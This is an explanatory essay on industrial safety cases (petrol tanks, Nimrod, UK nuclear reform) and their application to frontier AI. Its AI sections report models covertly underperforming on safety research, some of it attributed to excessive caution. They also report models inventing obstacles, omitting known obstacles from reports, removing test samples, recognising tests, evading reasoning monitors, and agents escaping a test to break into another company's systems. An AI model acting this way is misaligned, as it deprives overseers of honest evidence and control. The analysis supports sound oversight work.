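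A long list of admitted gaps does not prove that a company is honest. It could admit thirty minor problems and omit the jammed floats. It could also report every problem accurately and still fill the tank 200 times a year, in which case the evidence is honest but doesn't affect what the company does. A reviewer learns more from what the company did about each gap than from how many it lists.

### Features that prove little

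According to Haddon-Cave, authors often made military cases long to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". *Safety Case Development*, which draws on experience in the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries, warns that the volume of detailed analysis can make it hard to keep an overall picture of a system's safety. But a nuclear reactor has many parts and many ways to fail, so a ten-page case with no supporting material would be alarming.

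A short case can be sound if the hazard is simple. Suppose the terminal has a small diesel tank for its emergency generator, and staff fill it by hand from a 20-litre can. The tank stands in a metal tray that holds 60 litres. The claim could be that a spill during filling stays in the tray, because the tray holds three times as much as the can. The evidence would be a measurement of the tray, and the operating limits would be to bring one can at a time and to check that the tray is empty first. A reviewer could check all of this in ten minutes with a tape measure, and the argument needs no failure probabilities.

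A large diagram is no better than a long document as a sign that a case is genuine. Haddon-Cave has seen drawings in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warns of a "false comfort in complexity". A very precise number can impress readers in the same way. The theatrical version gives the tank's risk to three significant figures, although the assumption about shared causes alone can change that figure about elevenfold. ONR's list of symptoms includes using a numerical risk analysis to justify doing nothing without mentioning how uncertain the analysis is. Diagrams and calculations are still useful because they make the tank's argument easier to check.

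A signature shows who accepted responsibility for a safety case, but not whether that person read it carefully. Pennington compares the officer who signed off the Nimrod's case with the inspectors of a butcher involved in a disease outbreak. The butcher's food safety plan listed hygiene awards the business didn't have and gave physically impossible cooling speeds for meat. It also omitted bought-in products, and mistakes in handling those caused the outbreak. The inspectors missed these faults. Measuring the meat's temperature as it cooled could have exposed the false speeds, just as checking the equipment in person can expose a missing trip.

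Clean audits are the most persuasive of these features, because an auditor has examined something. In 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence about railway safety cases from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the crash. Major Holden, a safety consultant and former Inspector of Railways, said that audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought the auditors might lack skill, or might believe they only had to check compliance with the accepted safety case. They seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

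Holden was giving an opinion based on experience rather than survey results, but the petrol tank shows how the problem can arise. An auditor might confirm that the technicians did all 60 tests on time, used the right form and filed every job sheet. The audit would be clean even if nobody had compared the three failures with the rate in the case. Before giving any weight to a clean audit, a reviewer should find out whether the auditors compared the results with the claims or only checked that the records existed.

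## Why organisations produce paper safety, and whether safety case rules help

Railways, fuel depots and military aircraft have all had auditors who checked only whether records existed and consultants who wrote about equipment they had never seen. Some were careless, but competent people who mean well keep making the same mistakes, so researchers have looked for causes in what organisations use safety documents for.

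### Confidence without information

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that covered disasters nobody knew how to handle, such as a huge oil spill at sea or a nuclear accident that required evacuating Long Island. The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they relied on experience of events that looked similar, for example by treating a huge spill as a small one that needed more boats. The plan made an uncertainty that nobody could reduce look like a risk that somebody was managing, and the company could then ask for permission to carry on. Clarke did not regard this as simple lying, since planners can believe their own plans.

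Most safety cases deal with matters that are better understood. The petrol terminal can test its trips every month, but it can't test an overflow, so its figure for the chance that an overflow explodes and kills someone has to come from judgement. Printing this figure beside the test results makes the two look equally reliable.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors have far more to inspect than they can manage, so they check the organisation's system of control instead. The organisation responds by making that system easy to audit, with policies, forms and signatures. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people even when the auditor has learned little about the work.

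In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), the safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander gave the name "probative blindness" to the problem of an activity making people more confident than the information it produces can justify. The button test on the tank's trip is an example. It bypasses the float, yet a manager who sees twelve passes in a year will probably trust the trip more.

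Rae and David Provan then asked why organisations keep such activities going. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), they separate what people do in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and reports, from whether anyone gets hurt doing the job. Safety work can prevent injuries, but companies also do it to satisfy regulators and customers and to reassure themselves. It can serve those other purposes even when it prevents no injuries.

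Experience rarely corrects the mistake. If the terminal ignored its three failed tests and kept filling the tank 200 times a year, the tank might have 0.00014 fatal explosions a year, 14 times its target. A manager who ran it for 40 years would have a 99.4% chance of never seeing one. At a tank that just met its target, the chance would be 99.96%, so either manager would almost certainly retire believing that the safety case had worked.

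These theories rest on case studies and argument. They explain how paper safety can survive for decades among honest people, but nobody has used them to count how many safety cases are theatre.

### What each party gains from a long document

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the incentives, at least for nuclear power. It comes from a taskforce that the British Prime Minister set up to speed up nuclear projects, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. The review reports that operators overcomplicate their designs and documents to avoid challenges from regulators. Arguing with the regulator causes delay and may lose the operator some goodwill. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so operators have little financial reason to resist expensive demands.

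Consultants earn more from complicated work. They may also lose the next contract if they report a serious problem, but probably won't if they add 100 pages of harmless detail. According to Fingleton, some regulators also hire outside firms to assess the cases that operators submit. The people who will run the plant and the regulators who could shut it down can then both leave the argument to consultants, with one firm writing the case and another reviewing it.

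The regulator takes the blame if a plant it approved has an accident, but gets little credit for approving a safe plant quickly. An inspector who asks for another report doesn't pay for it. Fingleton thinks this leads people to use complex procedures to protect themselves, because an official who followed every step can defend a bad outcome.

At Winfrith in Dorset, for example, contractors had spent four years removing asbestos from a disused reactor when their approved work plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The site company had to obtain an asbestos licence, although its contractor already held one. Fingleton puts the cost at about £4 million for a 12-month delay and another £4.5 million for postponing the next phase. The extra licence duplicated records without changing how anyone did the work, so it made the work no safer, although the regulators might describe the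 episode differently.

Weak competition can't fully explain paper safety, which also occurs in industries that watch their costs. Oil companies owned the Buncefield depot, and its board never scrutinised the safety report. A company under commercial pressure may want a cheap document where a monopoly tolerates an expensive one, but both produce it to get permission to operate, and may have no further use for it once the regulator files it.

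### Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case"

*The Nimrod Review* tried to change these habits by changing the document. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "Risk Case", so that authors would begin with what could go wrong. He wanted it to follow six principles: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" meant that the organisation operating the aircraft should do most of the thinking itself, with help from the crews and mechanics, instead of outsourcing it.

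The principles have lasted better than the name "Risk Case". The Military Aviation Authority's manual and ONR's guidance for its inspectors both still use the term "safety case", but in the 2026 version of that guidance ONR asks for succinct language, easy access for users, and analysis in proportion to the hazard. A new name alone could not have done much, since a consultancy could charge just as easily for a long Risk Case.

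The term has recently reappeared at Calder Hall, the world's first commercial-scale nuclear power station, on the Sellafield site in Cumbria. The station stopped generating electricity more than 20 years ago, and its fuel has gone. *When a nuclear power station becomes a demolition site* (Nichol, 2026) describes a pilot "risk case" that compares nuclear, environmental and ordinary workplace risks. It showed that the remaining nuclear risk was small next to dangers such as heavy machinery and work at height, so demolition teams can use conventional excavators and methods where the risk allows.

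The pilot fits several of Haddon-Cave's principles, though Nichol doesn't credit him with the idea. The safety specialists and plant staff who would use the document helped to develop it, and they can update it as the building comes down. Nichol wrote for the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns the site, and gives no figures for accidents, cost or time saved. Calder Hall is also an easy place to simplify a safety case, because the worst hazard has already been removed.

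### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

A single nuclear project may need repetitive safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications, often running to tens of thousands of pages. In his final report, published in November 2025, Fingleton recommended a "reset" that would shorten safety cases and return them to their original purpose of helping the operator run the plant. Operators should agree early with the regulator that simplicity is a shared aim, and the people closest to the hazards should lead the search for redundant checks.

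The government replied in March 2026. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), told Parliament that the government accepted Fingleton's assessment and that its response addressed all 47 of his recommendations. ONR went further, writing in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) that the government had accepted all 47. The government aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, though some need new laws.

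ONR's new guide to safety cases, issued in June 2026, merges two older guides and tells inspectors where a separate nuclear argument adds little. Hospitals and universities manage their work with radiation through ordinary radiation risk assessments. If a nuclear site does similar work with no significant effect on nuclear safety, ONR usually accepts the same kind of assessment as an adequate safety case. The guide also warns against piling one pessimistic assumption on another, which can lead a company to spend money on a risk that exists mainly in its calculations.

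The next step is a revision of the Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR (2025) planned to publish the revised principles in summer 2026. In July it opened a consultation that closed on 18 September (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). It now expects to publish the final version in December 2026.

The old principles set a "basic safety objective" for several kinds of radiation dose. Once a plant met it, ONR no longer considered further examination of the case a reasonable use of its resources, but the operator still had to make any reasonably practicable improvement. The draft that ONR (2026) put out for consultation renames these values "regulatory focus levels" and raises some of them. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv):

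| Person and situation | 2014 value | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who doesn't work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Anyone off the site, normal operation | 0.02 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Person on the site, after a fault | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off the site, after a fault | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Fingleton traces the old objective of 0.02 mSv a year for people off the site to HSE's view that a risk of death of one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for the public. Radiation experts usually assume that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionately less. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight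 adds about 0.08 mSv.

On the same assumption, the new value of 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. This is five times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but one-twentieth of the level it calls unacceptable for the public. Fingleton argues that the old value was far too strict. The assumption is uncertain at such small doses, and he notes that some critics think it overestimates the risk.

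The change in what inspectors do may matter more than the numbers. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels. The law will still require the operator to make any reasonably practicable improvement, but ONR inspectors will not normally press for it. By contrast, HSE kept enforcing the rules on domestic gas even though the average risk was already very low.

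The new values may also be temporary. The government has promised an expert panel on how much nuclear risk people should tolerate, and ONR intends to update its framework again once the panel reports.

### Whether simpler cases will get less scrutiny

Campaign groups objected to these ideas in the ONR-NGO Forum's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce*, a response to Fingleton's interim report. They worried that "more proportionate" was a euphemism for "more lenient", and complained that the taskforce presented opinions without evidence. The final report only partly answers the complaint about evidence. It includes case studies such as Winfrith, but doesn't attribute them to particular submissions, partly so that people would speak openly. Readers therefore can't tell whether such episodes are typical.

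The groups cited a survey for ONR in 2024, in which 72% of stakeholders considered its regulation proportionate and 9% disagreed. At sites building new reactors, 75% agreed and nobody disagreed. These results weaken the claim that the regulator causes most of the delay. But the survey covered ONR's regulation, not the operators' own documents, so a company could consider its inspectors reasonable and still write hundreds of unnecessary pages as a precaution.

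Both sides accept that operators rarely challenge ONR formally, but they explain this differently. Fingleton thinks operators are reluctant to defend a sensible position. The campaign groups think ONR's decisions are usually justified, and doubt that a company as large as EDF is too timid to object. They point out that EDF fought a requirement to fit devices that drive fish away from the cooling water intakes at Hinkley Point C, its new power station in Somerset. That dispute was about environmental protection, so it doesn't show whether EDF would challenge ONR over a point in its safety case.

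An experienced assessor gives each side some support. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, reports that he hasn't seen an operator push back against the regulator, but has seen a design fail to gain acceptance because a less critical control system could change the behaviour of a more critical one. The equivalent at the terminal would be a stock-control computer that could switch off a trip. Bishop works for Adelard, which sells nuclear assurance, so his firm has an interest in thorough assessment. But the fault he describes is real, and reviewers can find faults of that kind only if they have the technical detail.

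Fingleton replies that he does not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expects it to improve, because reviewers struggle to find the important risks in very long documents. His argument is convincing where two regulators ask for the same information, or where a report repeats its own appendices. Bishop also confirms that experienced assessors are scarce, and an assessor who spends a week on a harmless pump has less time for a dangerous one.

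Fingleton's proposals for the defence sector are more doubtful. Military nuclear projects have three layers of checking, and he found that the later ones repeat the first layer's technical work. He wants the first layer to do most of the technical review. The second would check processes and look closely only at high-risk areas, and the third would check that the management arrangements work. This would save effort. But the auditors at Buncefield checked that a management system existed without finding out whether anyone used it, and QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. Reviewers in the second layer would need to examine the high-risk areas thoroughly, with access to the original records.

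Fingleton also wants ONR to assign someone outside each major project's team to challenge decisions that are too conservative. An outsider could well find unnecessary demands. But as he describes it, the job wouldn't include challenging decisions that are too lenient, so it could replace one bias with another. ONR could easily ask the same person to challenge both.

Whether scrutiny suffers depends on what operators remove. If a company cuts a safety case from 900 pages to 90, a reviewer should pick several claims from the old version and look for their evidence in the new one. The job sheets for the tank's trips needn't be in the main document, but an inspector should be able to open them from it. A company has probably cut the wrong part if it removed the description of its sensors but kept 20 pages of company policy.

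### Safety cases drafted by AI

Artificial intelligence may make safety cases much cheaper to write. Fingleton wants the nuclear industry to make full use of it as a tool for safety experts, and the government plans a programme to encourage its use in design and regulation. ONR used it, with human oversight, to help draft its revised principles.

Few studies have yet examined complete safety cases written by AI. In *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in standard argument patterns with the details of particular systems. The models could follow the patterns, but they mishandled some of the relationships between the parts and performed worse than human experts. Models have improved greatly since then, so a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

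A language model that has only the terminal's procedures could write a fluent and consistent account of monthly trip tests, but the account would omit that the technician cleans the float before testing it. Better drafting would not supply that fact. A human consultant who never leaves the office would miss it too, but the consultant needs weeks to write the text, and the fee limits how much of it a company will order. If a draft takes an hour, a company can have a longer case than before with less thought in it.

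The same model could be useful if the company gave it the original records. It could compare all 60 job sheets with the failure rate in the safety case and show that the three failures don't fit that rate, a comparison nobody made in the theatrical version of the tank's case. It could also search decades of maintenance records for leaks like those on the Nimrod. An engineer would then know where to look, but would still have to check each finding at the plant.

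ONR's June 2026 guide, which is advice to inspectors and not law, says a safety case "should" disclose where and how its authors used AI. A reviewer would find it much more useful to know which claims the AI wrote, which records it had, and who compared the result with the equipment than to read "AI assisted with drafting" on the cover.

### Whether safety case rules prevent accidents

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, questioned the whole safety case approach in a 2011 paper. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Her remark attracted attention while American campaigners and officials were debating how to regulate offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

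Wilkinson, the offshore safety official whose examples of modified platforms appeared at the start, reviewed Leveson's paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He replied that she gave no source for the claim and that published North Sea data did not support it. He was right to ask for a source, but he was also defending his own work, since he had worked for HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop the British regime.

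His own data don't show that the rules worked either. The figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect in 1993, so they can't be compared with the years before. Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret, because accidents could have fallen without safety cases. After Piper Alpha, responsibility for offshore safety passed to a different regulator, new rules on fire and explosion followed in 1995, and the disaster itself gave every operator a reason to be more careful.

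Wilkinson points out that the number of workers who miss work because of injuries is a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. For example, a platform can have few minor injuries even though its gas pipeline is badly maintained.

Major accidents are the right measure of whether safety case rules work, but they are too rare to provide strong evidence quickly. Suppose a region's platforms would have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of going 30 years without a disaster would be about 22% without safety cases and 47% with them, so 30 years without one would be only weak evidence that the rules had helped. Ruling out the old rate with the usual 95% confidence would take about 60 years without a disaster, and by then the region's equipment and workforce would have changed completely.

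Leveson and Wilkinson agree that few rigorous studies of safety case rules exist. Wilkinson relies mainly on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and companies may believe that a process helped them when it only made them more confident.

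Leveson also compared safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson objects that one organisation runs those submarines and has only a few classes of them, whereas even similar oil platforms usually differ in design and belong to different companies. Detailed rules suit equipment that varies little, as they did with power presses. Leveson's comparison shows that an organisation can manage a serious hazard well without safety cases, but not that the same rules would work offshore.

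Wilkinson's answer to the Nimrod example is less satisfactory. He calls the aircraft's safety case a "seriously flawed" model and thinks Leveson relied on it too heavily. He also argues that mature regimes such as Britain's already follow most of her recommendations. But Britain's regime for chemical and fuel sites was more than 20 years old when Buncefield exploded, and the depot had a safety report. A fair assessment has to include the cases companies write under the rules, because if defenders exclude every bad one as a departure from the proper method, no accident can count as evidence against the method.

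Wilkinson's argument for a capable regulator is stronger. He accepts Leveson's warning about confirmation bias, and says this bias is why Britain and Australia require a regulator to challenge the safety case rigorously. So a country that copies the paperwork without paying for skilled inspectors shouldn't expect the same results.

Experience in other industries is similarly mixed. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed how six British industries use safety cases. They thought safety cases could help hospitals look for risks before anyone was harmed, but noted criticism that the practice had sometimes encouraged box-ticking. They suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. The review did not measure the effect of safety cases on accidents.

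The best evidence that safety cases can help comes from individual plants. For example, one platform's operator discovered missing shutdown valves while preparing its case and paid for modifications. The analysis clearly led to a safer platform, but this example doesn't show how often that happens, or whether an ordinary inspection would have found the same problem for less money.

Regulators could learn more by counting events that are common enough to compare, such as gas leaks, failed trip tests and breaches of operating limits. They would have to record these events the same way before and after a rule change, and preferably also in an industry whose rules stayed the same. ONR could do this now by recording how often each site breaches a limit or misses a deadline for a safety improvement, then checking whether those figures get better or worse as operators shorten their safety cases.

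## What carries over to advanced AI systems

In 2024, several groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although there is little evidence that safety case rules prevent accidents. Developers train such a model on huge amounts of text and other data, then adjust its behaviour with further training. The same model may write software, answer medical questions or carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Nobody designs its responses one by one, so many engineering methods are hard to apply to it.

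### How safety cases reached AI developers

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential proposal for AI safety cases. In its version, the developer argues that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a stated setting over a stated period. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence that make up such a case. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme. Its staff helped to write one of the first worked templates, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

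Developers were already writing safety frameworks, company-wide policies that typically list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework. A company that argues a model is safe because it falls below every capability threshold must explain why those thresholds are set at the right level.

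Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). These commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own.

The AI laws that come closest to requiring a safety case require less than Britain does of offshore operators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which calls for something much like a safety case. Under the code, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains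 why the model's risks are acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold. Neither law requires developers to wait for a regulator to accept their argument. Britain's chemical regulations of 1984 similarly required a written account but no approval.

### The main lines of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. The comparisons with the petrol tank are added here:

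| Argument | What the developer claims | Rough equivalent for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't do the harm even without restrictions | The tank holds water |
| Control | The model could do the harm, but safeguards prevent it | The trips stop the petrol |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm, but reliably behaves as intended | The operator always stops the fill in time |
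| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe | An expert vouches for the tank |

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable, and this has begun in cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore can't argue that these models are too weak to do serious damage, and has to rely on its safeguards.

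A control argument assumes that some users, or the model itself, will look for the best way around the safeguards. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tries to find that way first.

Evidence of trustworthiness comes mostly from watching how a model behaves. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, trained two models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other, but rare, serious failures remained.

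Rare failures matter more for a model with many users. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million requests. A developer that tests it on a million requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. If users then send a billion requests a day, the model will fail this way about 100 times a day.

### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

Inability is the simplest of these arguments and the one researchers understand best. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model couldn't help an untrained person carry out some serious attack. Testing the attack itself would be dangerous, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need some of the same skills. Clymer and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues break the argument down in similar ways:

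| Claim | Typical evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest ways to do the harm | Review by outside experts | Some methods are secret |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't help with the real attack | Scores of novices and trained people on the same tasks | The developer chose tasks the model happens to be bad at |
| The model fails the proxy tasks | Test results, with an independent check | Someone marked the answers wrongly |
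| The testers got the model's best performance | Records of the instructions, tools and extra training they tried | The testers gave up too early, or the model held back |
| The model will stay incapable while people use it | Forecasts and continued testing | Someone gives it better tools or trains it further |

The fourth claim is especially hard to support. Success at a task proves that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions. Testers therefore also train the model on worked examples of the task. If it still fails, the evidence that it lacks the ability is much stronger, though the examples may have taught a method that doesn't suit the model.

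A developer can compensate for some of this doubt with a margin of safety. If the model fails even much easier versions of the task, a modest improvement in tools is unlikely to make it dangerous. The margin has to be larger if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone can then copy and retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw it.

Goemans and colleagues' template also has a gap that engineers would have found by applying their own rules. It divides attacks into familiar types, which testers can try, and new types that nobody has thought of. Its claim for the new types is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and its evidence is that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the case and withdraw the model if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The evidence supports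 a weaker claim, that the developer would notice a new attack and respond. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm might come faster than the response, and that a developer has strong reasons not to take a product off the market.

Even a perfect inability argument holds only for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as practical and potentially strong, but think that a model able to do half of a large economy's intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

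### Which engineering methods transfer

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to assembling the safety case. Nearly every step is difficult for general-purpose AI. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model, so it can't list the hazards of each use. It also has no detailed specification of how the model works to check the model against. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers analyse a range of representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

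**Hazard lists** transfer fairly well. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that developers' frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA, Nancy Leveson's method of examining each command in a system, on an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The main danger in this example is that the agent sends confidential code to outsiders.

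Several of the problems he found had little to do with the model's abilities. The staff responsible for shutting the agent down might delay because managers wanted to finish an urgent project and the staff lacked the authority to overrule them. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. A command to clear its memory might fail unnoticed because nobody had arranged to check. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed all three problems.

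Mylius worked from a published outline rather than a real company's system, and examined only one of the 18 hazards on his list in depth. He had no second team using another method, so the study can't show that STPA finds more than a good workshop would. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these problems. A trial at a real company would take little staff time. Google reported that two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in its own services that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

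**Failure statistics** transfer only for common failures. A developer can measure how often a model gives wrong answers, but not how often it will cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety objective: less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, by the usual rule of three divided by the probability. Goemans and colleagues decline to use a number because nobody can yet estimate the risk that precisely.

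**Independent protections** are still worth aiming for in advanced AI systems, but independence is even harder to establish than it was for the tank's trips. The tank missed its target when only a tenth of each trip's failures shared a cause. Two AI monitors built on the same model, or on models with similar training, could easily share far more than a tenth of their misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards, which are simple, thoroughly checked devices that keep a complicated system within safe bounds. For an AI agent that pays invoices, a guard could be a short program that blocks any payment above £500, regardless of the model's reasoning. A guard works when someone can define the danger as a measurable limit, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises bad medical advice or subtly faulty research.

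**Operating limits** transfer well, including to the period before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for them. It restarted one of the large runs on 28 August. A rule that no run starts until its protections are in place is much like the terminal's rule that no fill starts unless both trips are in service. But the terminal should set its rule before anything goes wrong, rather than after an incident as OpenAI did when it tightened its requirements.

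**Change control** also carries over, but AI developers have to do it very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each new model is a different system, so old test results support the new case only if the developer can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. Bloomfield and Rushby think software will have to do part of the updating by feeding new test results into the case.

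### Why a good test result may mean little

When a technician lifts the float on one of the tank's trips, the result is informative because engineers understand floats and valves well enough to say which differences between the test and a real fill matter. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI testing lacks similar theories to take a developer "from something measured to something useful". A model that behaves well in 10,000 conversations will probably behave well in similar ones, but nobody has a settled theory of what counts as similar. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable.

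Some models also recognise that they are being tested. A float can't do this, although a technician who cleans it before a test causes a similar error. Models like Astra write out some of their reasoning before solving a problem, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra mentioned being tested much more often in this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this weakened Apollo's results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests.

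An invented example shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise tests. Suppose an untrustworthy model behaves well in every test it recognises and badly in half of the others. Its chance of passing 20 tests in a row is about 1 in 156,000 if it recognises 10% of tests, and about 36% if it recognises 90%. The calculation treats the tests as independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, which would make passing all 20 more likely.

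Reading the model's reasoning gives developers some protection, but this protection is weakening too. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A safety case should include both findings, but the first makes the second harder to rely on.

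### When the AI that helps with the evidence holds back

Developers increasingly use AI for safety research, including some of the tests that a safety case would cite. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some of this research without telling anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the report at length, and *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives further details.

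OpenAI's researchers had noticed in August that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, a study of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

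Astra's refusals to help explained only a small part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded open refusals, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 5. Excluding the cases in which Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help left 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research. OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution, since some of the work involved tasks such as training models to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning, and didn't establish what in the training caused the behaviour.

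If an AI model undermines a safety test, an innocent motive does little to repair the safety case. In one example, Astra removed some of the samples from a safety test without clearly explaining why. A developer could cite the result of such a test in good faith, and its monitors might not warn it, since OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour. The same problem affects AI red teams. Suppose an AI assistant has a 16% chance of finding a weakness on each independent attempt. It would miss the weakness in all ten of ten attempts about 17% of the time, or about 35% of the time if quiet underperformance cut its chance per attempt to 10%. A report that the red team found nothing would then be much weaker evidence, although it would read the same.

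The finding also makes an assumption in Goemans and colleagues' template outdated. In 2024 they thought models were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately in a test. Astra held back while assisting researchers, and not to hide its abilities, so its behaviour was not quite the same, but a developer can no longer treat covert underperformance as hypothetical.

A developer could guard against this by planting known weaknesses and checking whether the AI finds them, or by giving the same task to a different model. Neither method is certain to work, because the AI may recognise a planted weakness as a test, and both models may have the same reluctance. The safety case should at least state which model produced each piece of evidence, so that the developer knows which claims to reopen after a discovery like OpenAI's.

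### Whether AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly object that proposed AI safety cases justify releasing a finished model and neglect the decisions made while developing it. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not merely because they passed their flight tests. For AI, such choices include what data to leave out of training and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. A case that begins after training can easily become what Tim Kelly called "apologetic", because by then the developer has spent the money and wants to release the model.

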